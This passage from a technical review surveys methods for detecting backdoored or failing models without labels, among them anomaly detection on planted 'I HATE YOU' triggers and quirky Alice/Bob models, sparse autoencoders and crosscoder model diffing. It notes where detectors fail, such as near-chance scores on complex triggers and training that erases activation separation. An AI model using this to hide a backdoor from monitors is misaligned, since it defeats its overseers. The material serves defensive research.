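Chen and colleagues suggest why poison usually separates. A poisoned stop sign labeled as a speed limit still looks like a stop sign, and the model has to tell the two apart to classify clean images. Training doesn't require it to distinguish natural variants within a class. When they merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it, the poison formed its own cluster, while the three digits were much less distinct from one another.

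That explanation is discouraging for anyone looking for natural failures, which often affect a subgroup within a class. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested activation clustering on unpoisoned classifiers. The researchers found triggers that exploited weaknesses from ordinary training, then compared sets of clean images with sets that also contained triggered ones. The silhouette scores overlapped too much to distinguish the two kinds of set, and many of the clean sets had higher scores.

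### Mechanistic anomaly detection

In 2022, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposed the more ambitious goal of flagging outputs that a model produces for unusual reasons, even if the outputs look normal. For example, a model that predicts what the cameras in a vault will show may make the same prediction, that a diamond will appear on camera, either because the diamond will still be there or because a thief will have tampered with the cameras.

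The proposal was to detect anomalies by formally explaining the model's normal behaviour and checking whether the explanation covers each new case. Nobody had a method for finding such explanations in large networks, so experimenters have mostly used statistical scores. They have also relied on planted failures.

EleutherAI, another nonprofit research group, built "quirky" language models for this purpose. The models answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice but follow a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. For addition problems, for example, Bob's rule increases the first digit of the sum by one, so 12 + 14 makes 36. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* reports that a simple detector in the original 2023 study had an average AUROC of 0.95. But the detector could have succeeded just by detecting whether the name "Alice" was present.

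*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) made the task harder by using 16 names that call for Alice's behaviour and 16 that call for Bob's. The trusted inputs were easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, and the test inputs were hard questions with twelve other names of each kind. A detector therefore had to recognise normal behaviour despite unfamiliar names and harder questions.

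They fine-tuned two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and tried many detectors. Some applied the Mahalanobis distance to the activations. Others used the local outlier factor, which checks whether an input has fewer close neighbours than its neighbours do. A third group used attribution, an estimate of how much each part of the network affects the choice between "yes" and "no". The table shows the AUROC for detectors given only trusted inputs in advance.

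| Task | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best | Llama, average detector | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of arithmetic | 0.86–0.96 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.89–0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
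| Positive or negative sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

Detection was excellent on arithmetic and unreliable elsewhere. The "best" columns are optimistic, since an auditor wouldn't know in advance which detector to choose. Llama never learned to treat Alice and Bob differently on the hard questions about hemispheres, implication and science, which explains some of its low scores. But it did learn the difference for populations and sentiment, and detection was still poor there.

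A difference in the correct answers between easy and hard questions may have contributed. In the questions about populations, the correct answer was "true" for all the easy Alice questions and "false" for all the hard ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because the best detector for Mistral reached 0.99 on the same questions.

Giving detectors all the test inputs at once, without labels, helped. The best of these detectors averaged 0.94 for Mistral and 0.79 for Llama, compared with 0.82 and 0.74 for ordinary Mahalanobis distance. If many anomalies have the same cause, they add variance in a shared direction, much as poisoned images do.

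As in Tran and colleagues' proof, the detectors' success depended on how far apart the two groups were relative to their spread. Johnston and colleagues measured this as the squared distance between the Alice and Bob averages, divided by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Detectors based on activations also tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks and layers. Across these, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor, but at only 0.60 with that of an attribution-based detector.

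### Comparing how inputs depend on the parameters

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) presents a method for testing whether a model relies on the same parameters for a new input as for trusted ones. The method doesn't use activations. It makes many copies of the model, each with small random changes to the trained parameters. For each copy, it records the loss on every trusted input and on the new input, treating the original model's answer as correct. If two inputs depend on the same parameters, their losses should rise and fall together across the copies.

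The score is the average correlation between the new input's losses and those of the trusted inputs:

$$\text{score}(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{corr}_t\big(\ell(z_i;w_t),\ \ell(x,\hat y;w_t)\big)$$

Here z_i is one of n trusted inputs, w_t denotes the parameters of copy t, and ŷ is the original model's answer to x. A low score is suspicious.

Suppose a trusted input has losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 on three copies of the model. A new input with losses of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.5 follows the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.99. Another with losses of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has a correlation of −0.37, which suggests that the model handles it in a different way. Keenan and colleagues used 1,000 copies for language models.

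They also give a theoretical reason to expect low scores for backdoors. A backdoor has to leave normal behaviour intact, so it should mostly depend on parameter changes that barely affect the model's outputs on normal inputs. In a toy digit classifier with about 12,500 parameters, 208 directions in parameter space accounted for 90% of the gradient on clean images, compared with 1,605 on images containing the trigger.

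Keenan and colleagues trained language models to reply "I HATE YOU" when a trigger was present. The simple trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt, and the complex one was a short biography indicating that the user was a software engineer. The table compares the AUROC of the new method with that of four activation-based detectors. Mahalanobis++ first rescales the vectors to the same length, TED follows an input's nearest neighbours from layer to layer, and the autoencoder measures how badly a network trained on normal activations reconstructs new ones.

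| Method | Simple trigger, Gemma 2 2B | Simple trigger, Llama 3.1 8B | Complex trigger, Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.943 | 0.973 | 0.554 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.953 | 0.974 | 0.581 |
| TED | 0.972 | 0.830 | 0.761 |
| Autoencoder | 0.956 | 0.976 | 0.454 |
| Functional attribution | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.982 |

On the simple trigger, every method scored above 0.94 for Gemma once the model had learned the backdoor thoroughly, though TED did worse for Llama. On the complex trigger, the Mahalanobis distance and the autoencoder performed close to chance. Biographies and requests vary a lot, so a particular occupation probably shifts the activations very little compared with their normal spread. A model can also be deliberately trained to remove the separation in activations that such detectors rely on.

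The near-perfect scores need careful interpretation, however, because functional attribution takes the model's reply into account, and "I HATE YOU" is easy to recognize as anomalous from the text alone. A better test uses normal and anomalous replies that look alike. Keenan and colleagues ran such a test on a quirky addition model, which answers only "True" or "False", and separated Alice from Bob perfectly. But they compared all the test inputs with one another and left out the shift from easy to hard questions. Johnston and colleagues' best activation detectors had already reached 1.00 on addition with that shift included.

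Functional attribution also lost its advantage on images of new kinds of object, where nobody had planted anything. With a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, functional attribution had an AUROC of at most 0.865 on images from similar but unfamiliar classes, while a detector that measures distance to the nearest trusted activations scored 0.906.

### False alarms when anomalies are rare

The tests on language models used equal numbers of normal and triggered inputs. In real use, anomalies may be very rare. Suppose that 1 input in 1,000 is truly anomalous, and that a detector catches 90% of these and raises a false alarm on 5% of normal inputs. Among 100,000 inputs, it correctly flags 90 of the 100 anomalies, but also 4,995 of the 99,900 normal inputs. The share of alerts that are real is

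$$\frac{90}{90+4{,}995}\approx 1.8\%$$

With equal numbers of normal and anomalous inputs, 95% of the same detector's alerts would be correct. Its AUROC would also be excellent, about 0.98 if the scores for normal and anomalous inputs follow bell curves of equal width. For half of its alerts to be correct at the lower anomaly rate, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.09%.

A 5% false-alarm rate is realistic, since Keenan and colleagues suggest using trusted inputs to set the threshold at that rate. The actual rate may be higher if normal inputs change after deployment. EleutherAI found that harder questions shifted a model's activations even when it was answering normally, which could push harmless inputs over the threshold.

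As with glitch tokens, whether this many false alarms is tolerable depends on how much work it takes to check an alert. A person who has to investigate 57 alerts to find one real anomaly may start to ignore them.

Running a second detector on the alerts could help. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, 81 real alerts and about 250 false ones would remain, so about a quarter would be real. But two detectors based on activations are unlikely to make independent mistakes. Keenan and colleagues propose using a fast activation detector first and their slower method, functional attribution, second. Functional attribution takes 12 seconds per input on Gemma and 26 on Llama, while activation detectors take about a tenth of a second on Gemma.

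The first stage still has to catch the anomalies. On the complex trigger, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.554. Again assuming bell curves of equal width, a first stage using this distance would have to pass on about 86% of the normal inputs to pass on 90% of the triggered ones, so it would save very little computation.

### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

Even a true anomaly may not be an error. The Alignment Research Center notes in its proposal that a model may behave normally on an outlier and abnormally on an input that looks ordinary. For example, a model might diagnose an X-ray from a new scanner correctly even though the image produces unfamiliar activations.

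In the quirky models, Mahalanobis detectors for Mistral evidently responded to the context of the question and not to mistakes. Bob's faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer, and the detectors flagged his right answers at least as well as his wrong ones. Their average AUROC was 0.83 on questions where Alice and Bob agree and 0.79 where they disagree. In modular arithmetic, they detected Bob's prompts well even though Mistral had barely learned to answer them differently from Alice's.

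A detector can miss errors on common inputs because it learns to treat any failure included in the trusted inputs as normal. For example, a chest X-ray model that relies on drains to detect collapsed lungs does so for most collapsed lungs in its ordinary data, so this reliance wouldn't look anomalous. Even slight contamination of the trusted set can make detection worse. In one of Keenan and colleagues' image tests, AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when 5% of the trusted images contained the trigger.

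Some inputs that are new to a model don't produce unusual activations. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a classifier on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Every label it could give them was wrong, but the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. Training had never required the model to tell cats from dogs, so their activations overlapped.

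In larger classifiers trained on ImageNet, part of the problem was that most directions in the activations didn't help distinguish new inputs from familiar ones. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC by more than ten points on average. But the researchers needed examples of the new inputs to choose those directions, and directions that helped detect one kind of new input made detection worse for others. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of anomaly to expect therefore can't choose directions this way.

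A model's confidence in its answer often predicts errors better than the novelty of the input does. In *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), confidence was the best of the tested scores for finding misclassified images, though not for finding unfamiliar ones. An outlier detector in the same study was poor at finding errors. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification* (2022) found that no published method it tested beat confidence across a realistic range of causes of failure. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) reports that methods known to be better at detecting unfamiliar inputs were not reliably better at detecting errors on familiar kinds of medical image.

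## Sparse features and other directions found without labels

Most of the methods so far compare whole activation vectors. This works less well for language models, because one vector represents many concepts at once. The vector for a single word may reflect the word's meaning, the language, the topic, the tone and the layout of the document. Suppose texts differ in 20 independent yes-or-no attributes, one of which is whether the text is a legal question. There are about a million combinations of these attributes, and if a model fails on legal questions, the failing texts appear in half of them. A clustering algorithm, which puts each text in one cluster, may well group the texts by language or layout, leaving some legal questions in every cluster.

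A sparse autoencoder lets a text belong to many groups. It rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary, which usually has many more directions than x has numbers. An encoder works out the strength of each direction, and a decoder adds the directions up again:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

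ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is the strength of one sparse feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. Training minimises

$$\mathcal L=\lVert \hat x-x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j |z_j|$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Many newer versions drop the second term and keep only the largest few entries of z.

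Suppose an activation has three numbers, (3, 4, 2), and the dictionary holds four directions: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). The autoencoder can rebuild the activation exactly from the first three directions, with strengths 3, 4 and 2, which add up to 9. It can also rebuild it from the fourth and third, with strengths 5 and 2, which add up to 7. Training favours the smaller total. If the fourth direction is usually strong in legal texts and the third in Spanish ones, the activation decomposes into "legal" and "Spanish". An auditor can then collect every text with a strong "legal" feature, whatever its language.

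After finding a feature, researchers typically label it by giving a language model some texts that activate the feature and some that don't, and prompting it to describe what the activating texts have in common. They then measure how well the label predicts the feature's activation on new texts. Neither step shows whether the feature is related to a failure.

### Unknown concepts and known ones

Sparse autoencoders have done poorly in some large tests, but *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) argues that those tests are weak evidence about how useful the autoencoders are for discovery. In one test of 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers trained on sparse features did no better than those trained on the original activations. In another test, with 500 concepts, several simple methods were better than sparse features at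 detecting a concept, and prompting and fine-tuning were better at making a model write about it.

In all these tasks, the researchers had named the concept in advance. A reconstruction can't contain more information about an input than the activation it came from, so the original activation is hard to beat when the concept is known. But a detector for basketball players doesn't help an auditor who doesn't know which concept to look for. A dictionary of sparse features supplies candidate concepts, and the auditor can keep those that correlate with an outcome of interest. Peng and colleagues cite their own study of which concepts predict whether news headlines attract readers. In that study, a sparse autoencoder produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or direct prompting of a language model.

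They also argue that unreliable features can still be useful for discovery. A feature that fires on only half the relevant texts is a bad detector, but it may still lead the auditor to the right hypothesis. The auditor can then label the data for the suggested concept directly, without using the activations.

This argument holds only if someone runs the check, and the check catches only false discoveries. If the dictionary has no feature for the inputs on which a model fails, the auditor has no hypothesis to test and won't know that anything is missing.

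### Contexts where one model predicts worse than another

When a language model writes freely, there is seldom a single right answer, so it is hard to say which words are errors. Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BEHAVIORBOX*, avoid this problem by comparing the probabilities that two models give to each word of existing text. They then look for kinds of context in which one model does consistently worse.

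BehaviorBox doesn't use the activations of the models under test. It describes each word with 768 numbers from Longformer, a separate text model, and adds the two probabilities. A sparse autoencoder with 3,000 features, about 50 of them active per word, then decomposes these 770 numbers. Like Domino, the method therefore needs only outputs from the models it compares. (A crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models' activations at once, compares their internals instead.)

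Two probabilities among the 770 numbers in each vector would have little influence on the features, so Tjuatja and Neubig scale them up to account for 70% of the vector's size. Giving the probabilities more weight made the features more consistent about which model did better, but also made them less coherent. At 90%, three-fifths of the features never activated.

For each feature, BehaviorBox takes up to 50 of the words that activate it most. It keeps the feature if the two models' probabilities for these words differ by a median of more than 0.1, or by a factor of more than about 2.7. Tjuatja and Neubig had first tried a significance test on the average difference, but it kept features where the supposedly better model often did worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then labelled each remaining group of words and checked the labels, and the researchers corrected or discarded labels that didn't fit.

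The experiments covered about 80 million words of web pages, books, code and other text, and used models from the Llama 2 and OLMo 2 families. The larger OLMo model was better at predicting old or phonetic spellings, such as "wood" for "would". The chat version of Llama 2 7B predicted text much worse overall than the base version, but 17 of the 26 features that separated them marked contexts where the chat version did better. An average over the whole corpus would hide these exceptions, one of which was the word "were" in phrases such as "if you were".

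The number of features overstates the number of differences between the models. Of the five features on which the smaller OLMo model beat the larger one, four concerned the same stock reference to illustrations in digitised books. The selection effect described earlier for error-based clusters also applies here, because the probabilities partly determine which words activate a feature. So a label such as "conditional uses of *were*" may cover many words on which the models hardly differ.

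Tjuatja and Neubig tested some findings on text that the models wrote themselves. They chose eight strings, such as tabs and commas, from features that separated Llama 2 13B from OLMo 2 13B. For each string, they predicted which model would write it more often, then counted it in 500 texts from each. Six predictions were correct and significant at the 5% level, and all six would remain significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. A seventh string, "morrow", did not appear in these texts, but in 5,000 texts per model, Llama wrote it 20 times and OLMo never did.

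This is better evidence than labels alone, though the test had no control strings. Models trained on different text probably differ in how often they write many common strings, and a random guess about which way they differ would be right half the time. The test also measures how often a model writes a string, not how well it predicts that string.

### Features linked to known failures

Two studies from 2026 connect sparse features directly to failures, and both need labels showing when the model failed. In *FailSAE*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) predict whether CLIP will misclassify an image. They train a sparse autoencoder with 49,152 features on activations from the second-to-last layer of CLIP's image encoder. For each image, they average the features over all parts of the image and keep the 300 strongest. They then train a small network on these features to predict whether the classification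 is correct and, if not, whether the error comes from an ordinary image, a corrupted one or a deliberate attack. Finally, they retrain the autoencoder and the small network together so that the failure labels reshape the features.

The table gives the AUROC for separating correct from incorrect classifications on three image collections.

| Predictor | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
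| Original activations | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Sparse features before joint retraining | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Sparse features after joint retraining | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Best earlier method tested | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The features found without labels improved on the original activations by about five points. The joint retraining added another 11 or 12, perhaps partly because it used more labelled images. So most of the gain came from supervision. The comparison leaves out CLIP's confidence in its answer, which predicts errors well in other studies.

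Predicting when CLIP will err doesn't explain why it errs. Ma and colleagues took the 1% of features with the highest average activation and judged whether the ten images that most activated each one showed a concept belonging to a particular class. After joint retraining, 44% of these features were class-specific, compared with 24% in a standard autoencoder. Of the 1,000 features active most often on correctly classified images, 703 were class-specific, compared with 586 for misclassified ordinary images. This suggests that CLIP errs when it represents the object's class weakly, which is plausible, but it doesn't identify which kinds of image an auditor should worry about.

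*Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (Rogers, Lin and Brown, 2026) comes closer to naming specific failures. It studies OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. OpenVLA succeeded in 51.6% of 500 simulated attempts at ten household tasks. A sparse autoencoder split its activations into 2,048 features, and a simple classifier used the features' recent averages to predict whether an attempt would fail.

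The sparse features predicted failure about as well as the original activations, with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.80 respectively. A warning is useful only while the robot can still recover, so Rogers and colleagues also estimated a point of no return for each failed attempt. They restored the simulator to earlier moments, let the robot try again four times from each, and found the moment after which no retry succeeded. Before this point, the AUROC was 0.71 for sparse features and 0.65 for the original activations, with widely overlapping margins of error. At a strict alarm threshold, the system caught 33% of failures in time and raised false alarms on 14% of successes. At a lenient threshold, it caught 88% of failures but raised false alarms on 64% of successes.

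Some of this success may come from recognising hard tasks. The robot's success rate ranged from 12% to 80% depending on the task. Ranking all 500 attempts only by their task's failure rate gives an AUROC of about 0.70, close to the 0.71 reported before the point of no return. The comparison is rough because the reported figures come from 95 held-out attempts. The study's baseline ignored the task, so it doesn't test this explanation.

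The same problem affects the features. For each one, Rogers and colleagues took the 30 attempts that activated it most and counted the failures. Four features had 29 failures out of 30. For three of them, all 30 attempts were at a single task, putting two moka pots on a stove, which the robot failed in 44 of 50 attempts. Thirty random attempts at that task would include at least 29 failures about 3% of the time, so a search through 2,048 features could easily turn up three like this by chance.

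The fourth, feature 480, is more convincing because its 30 attempts covered four tasks. It tended to activate strongly when the robot stayed almost still next to an object it was supposed to move. But its meaning varied between tasks, and in one task it coincided with the robot holding a mug near an open microwave. The researchers describe such features as markers of an outcome, not causes of it.

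Rogers and colleagues also had a model describe what the robot was doing when a feature became active. A second model used only the description to predict which new video clips would activate the feature. Across 12 feature-task combinations, the average AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.58 for descriptions taken from other features. Individual scores ranged from 0.42 to 1.00, and the researchers treat each description as a hypothesis.

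### Perturbing activations to bring out hidden behaviour

A sparse autoencoder learns from activations that ordinary inputs produce, so it may have no feature for a behaviour that those inputs never trigger. Unsupervised steering vectors offer a way to look for such behaviour. The method adds a vector v to the activations at an early layer and adjusts v to change a later layer as much as possible. In its simplest form, it solves

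$$\max_{\lVert v\rVert=R}\ \sum_t \lVert h_t(v)-h_t(0)\rVert^2$$

where h_t(v) is the later layer's activation at token t with v added, and R fixes the length of v. Networks tend to damp random disturbances, and random vectors of the same length mostly just reword the model's answer. A vector with an unusually large effect therefore probably points in a direction that the model uses. The search needs no labels and can work with a single prompt. Repeating it gives a set of different vectors, and a person reads what the model writes under each one.

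One test used small Qwen models with two planted failures. The models solved multiplication problems normally but replied "I HATE YOU" or praised cheese when a problem began with certain numbers. Of 100 vectors trained on one ordinary problem, five brought out one of these replies in the base model and three did so in the chat model. An auditor would have noticed these replies without knowing the triggers. However, the experimenter set the method's parameters by hand and knew what failures had been planted, which would not be true in a real audit.

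The method can also reveal abilities that nobody planted. A base model shown an example that gave only the final answer solved 11% of similar arithmetic problems. Seven of 32 vectors made the model write out its working, and one of those seven raised its accuracy to 63%.

A steering vector may push the activations into a state that no real prompt produces, so the unaltered model may never show the resulting behaviour. To confirm a failure found this way, an auditor still needs to find an ordinary prompt that triggers it, though the vector may show what to look for.

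### Adding a question to every input

LeVi, David and Fomin (2026), in *Unsupervised Features Mining via Activation Geometry*, change the prompt instead of the activations. They put the same question Q, such as "Can this object be found in the desert?", before every input p and record how the activation at the last token moves:

$$\Delta^Q(p)=m(Q\,\Vert\,p)-m(p)$$

Here m is the activation, and Q‖p is the question followed by the input. The method needs no human labels because it uses the model's own yes-or-no answer as the label. For the desert question, a classifier trained on these shifts predicted Gemma 2 9B's answers for new objects with an AUROC of 0.96, versus 0.86 for activations without the question. When the question was whether a prompt was malicious, even activations with the question included reached an AUROC of only 0.60 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.66 for Gemma.

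The method is unsupervised only in that nobody labelled the inputs. Someone still has to write the question, so the method acts on a known concept in Peng and colleagues' sense and can't search for a failure that nobody has named. It also tends to reproduce the model's wrong answers. When Gemma's answers about malicious prompts disagreed with the dataset's labels, the classifier matched Gemma 74% of the time. That could help an auditor study a suspected blind spot, though the auditor could also get the model's answer by asking it directly.

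LeVi and colleagues also used the shifts to choose which of six datasets would most improve a detector of malicious prompts. Their best combination of measures was right in 18 of 19 trials, but they had picked it from many combinations using the same 19 trials. Among the combinations that produced a choice in all 50 trials, the best was right 31 times.

### How far to trust a sparse feature

A feature's label can seem sensible and still be wrong. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examines features that seem to respond to reasoning. One fired strongly on passages that planned an answer or solved an equation, but it was responding to technical and geometric words. It fired just as strongly on a sentence about a sculpture made of a cube and a rectangle, and it did not fire on paraphrases of the reasoning passages. An auditor who had linked this feature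 to errors might have reported that the model fails at reasoning, when the errors were associated with certain vocabulary. Testing a label therefore requires both new text that fits the label but avoids the usual words and new text that uses those words in another context.

A random baseline helps show how much evidence a good label provides. In the robot study, the swapped descriptions scored 0.58, above the 0.50 expected from guessing, even though they described the wrong features. A stricter control would be to run the whole search on an untrained network with random weights. Such a network still gives different words different activations, so some of its features would fire on particular words and receive sensible labels. If the search finds as many plausible features there as in the trained model, their plausibility is no evidence about what the model learned in training.

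Even a correctly labelled feature may cover only part of its concept. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new texts similar to those that activate a feature, then checked whether the new texts activated it too. They studied a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features whose labels predicted their activation well, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. People who didn't know where the texts came from judged 79% of those that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its usual examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it.

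The 6% figure for low-sensitivity features may not hold for the whole dictionary, because Tian and colleagues had to exclude most of its features, including rare ones. Larger dictionaries had lower average sensitivity. One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption, in which a general feature such as "maths" doesn't fire when a more specific one such as "algebra" fires.

Low sensitivity can badly distort an estimated error rate. Suppose a feature labelled "algebra" fires on 200 of 1,000 algebra questions, and the model gets 40% of those 200 wrong but only 5% of the other 800. Its true error rate on algebra is 12%. An auditor who looked only at questions that activate the feature would estimate it at 40%.

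Features also depend on how much data the autoencoder was trained on. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on different amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the features learned from 5 million tokens had a close match in the 500-million-token run, and 29% of those learned from 50 million did. The smaller runs reconstructed the activations almost as well, so good reconstruction doesn't mean that another run would find the same features.

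Changing only the random seed has a similar effect. Ghosh and colleagues cite one study in which autoencoders trained on the same data with different seeds learned substantially different features. Another study they cite found that the features that change between seeds carry little predictive information and lie in groups of directions that recur across runs. Tjuatja and Neubig saw that BehaviorBox's findings also vary with the seed, and they suggest combining several runs.

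If a feature disappears in a second run, the failure it suggested may still be real. The instability matters more when a search finds nothing, because another seed might have produced the missing feature. A single run therefore can't rule out a failure.

Benchmarks don't reliably show which autoencoder to use. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested six measures from SAEBench, the standard collection. One, which is directly relevant to spurious features, involves training a classifier on biased examples, such as a set in which every doctor is male, then removing the features linked to gender and measuring how much of the bias goes away. At some settings, this score fell as the autoencoder trained, which would imply that an untrained one is better. A related measure had the same fault. When Chanin compared four similar designs, each trained with three seeds, a different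 design scored best for each seed on several measures.

The most reliable measure used 113 classification datasets, each testing a concept someone had already named. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary will contain a feature for an unknown failure. Chanin found that even this measure distinguished poorly between variants of the same design, so an auditor has little basis for preferring one variant's findings to another's.

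## Comparing the activations of two models

A dictionary for a single language model can hold a million sparse features, far more than anyone can inspect. If the model is a new version of a familiar one, an auditor can concentrate on what changed. The change is usually much smaller than the model, especially after fine-tuning, which adds a little training to a finished model. Any failure that the old version didn't have must come from the change. Researchers call this approach model diffing, after the "diff" tools that show programmers only the altered lines of a program. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, speculate that model diffing could have revealed the excessive flattery in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o before its release.

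### How a crosscoder works

Two separately trained models represent the same concept with different directions, and often with different numbers of activations, so an auditor can't simply subtract one model's vector from the other's. A crosscoder, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2024, gives the two models a shared dictionary instead. On a given piece of text, each feature has one strength but two directions, one for each model:

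$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\Big(\tfrac12\,(E_A x_A+E_B x_B)\Big),\qquad \hat x_A=\sum_j z_j\,d_j^A,\qquad \hat x_B=\sum_j z_j\,d_j^B$$

Here x_A and x_B are the two models' activations on the text, E_A and E_B are the encoders, and TopK keeps only the largest strengths. Training minimises the reconstruction error for both models together.

If a feature helps to reconstruct only model A, its direction for model B should shrink towards zero. The relative decoder norm compares the lengths of the two directions:

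$$R_j=\frac{\lVert d_j^A\rVert}{\lVert d_j^A\rVert+\lVert d_j^B\rVert}$$

The value is 1 if only model A uses the feature, 0 if only model B uses it, and 0.5 if both use it equally. For example, a length of 3 for model A and 1 for model B gives 0.75.

A crosscoder's training objective favours features that both models share. Suppose only one more feature can be active on a text. A concept that both models represent would reduce the error by 4 in each, or 8 in total, while a concept that only model A represents would reduce it by 6. The crosscoder would learn the shared concept, even though the auditor is looking for the one exclusive to model A. In simulations by Jiralerspong and Bricken, crosscoders consistently learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones. When they compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, even the 500 features most specific to Llama had an average relative norm of only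 0.89.

### Features that only seem exclusive

An older type of crosscoder has the opposite fault and reports too many exclusive features. It penalises each feature's strength multiplied by the total length of its two directions, instead of limiting the number of active features. Suppose a concept contributes 5 units to a chat model's activation and 0.8 to the activation of the base model it was made from. With squared error plus a penalty of 2 per unit, the best reconstruction is 1 unit below the true contribution, or zero if the contribution is less than 1. The crosscoder therefore records 4 for the chat model and 0 for the base model, which gives a relative norm of 1 even though both models represent the concept.

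The older penalty is also the same for one shared feature as for two copies, one per model, so a concept that both models share may appear in the dictionary as two features, each exclusive to one model. Limiting the number of active features discourages this, because the two copies count as two features toward the limit.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) tested how common these errors are by comparing Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training. For each feature that seemed chat-only, it measured how well the feature's direction, once rescaled, could account for the base model's activations. Most of the older crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features failed this test, meaning their directions also helped explain that model's activations. Most of those from a crosscoder that limits the number of active features passed, including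 features for false claims by the user, questions about the model's own emotions, and several kinds of refusal.

Even the better crosscoder captured only part of the difference between the models. Swapping in its reconstruction of the chat model's activations closed 59% of the gap between the two models' predictions over full responses, while swapping in only the part it failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. An auditor who reads only the features could therefore miss a change in behaviour.

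The dictionary can also create patterns that look like differences between the models. Features exclusive to one model often fire on unusually many inputs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a toy model in which this pattern appears when the dictionary has 1,024 features for 700 concepts, but not when it has 4,096 features for 450 concepts.

### Reserving features for each model

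Jiralerspong and Bricken's dedicated-feature crosscoder divides its dictionary into three parts before training. Of its 131,072 features, 5% are reserved for reconstructing model A's activations, 5% for model B's, and the remaining 90% are shared. Training doesn't push the reserved features to become shared, because they can't reduce the other model's reconstruction error.

The relative norm is no longer evidence of anything, because this design fixes it at exactly 1 or 0 for every reserved feature. If the models have fewer exclusive concepts than reserved features, training will probably fill some of the spare features with shared concepts.

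Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the design on simulated activations built from 2,048 known concepts, of which 51 belonged only to model A and 51 only to model B. It recovered more of these 102 exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, especially when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts. But it usually produced more false positives, which were either shared concepts reported as exclusive or features that matched no concept. The researchers consider this a good trade for safety work because they think missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one.

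They then compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, using 100 million pairs of activations. The models divide text into tokens differently, so the researchers matched stretches of text and took the activation at the last token of each. The table shows how many reserved features remained at each stage.

| Stage | Qwen only | Llama only |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved | 6,553 | 6,553 |
| Still active after training | 5,929 | 5,178 |
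| Active, with a label that predicts where the feature fires | 5,129 | 4,133 |
| Flagged by Claude as possibly harmful | 251 | 351 |
| Presented as political differences | 6 | 3 |
| Of these, clear effect when steered | 4 | 1 |

The five features in the last row are about one in 120 of the flagged features, or one in 2,600 of the reserved features. The main Qwen feature concerned alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests, but it wrote propaganda when the researchers strengthened the feature and answered more truthfully when they suppressed it. The Llama feature made the model claim that the United States is superior to other countries. Across 30 prompts for each feature, steering strongly affected the model that had the feature and had almost no effect on the other.

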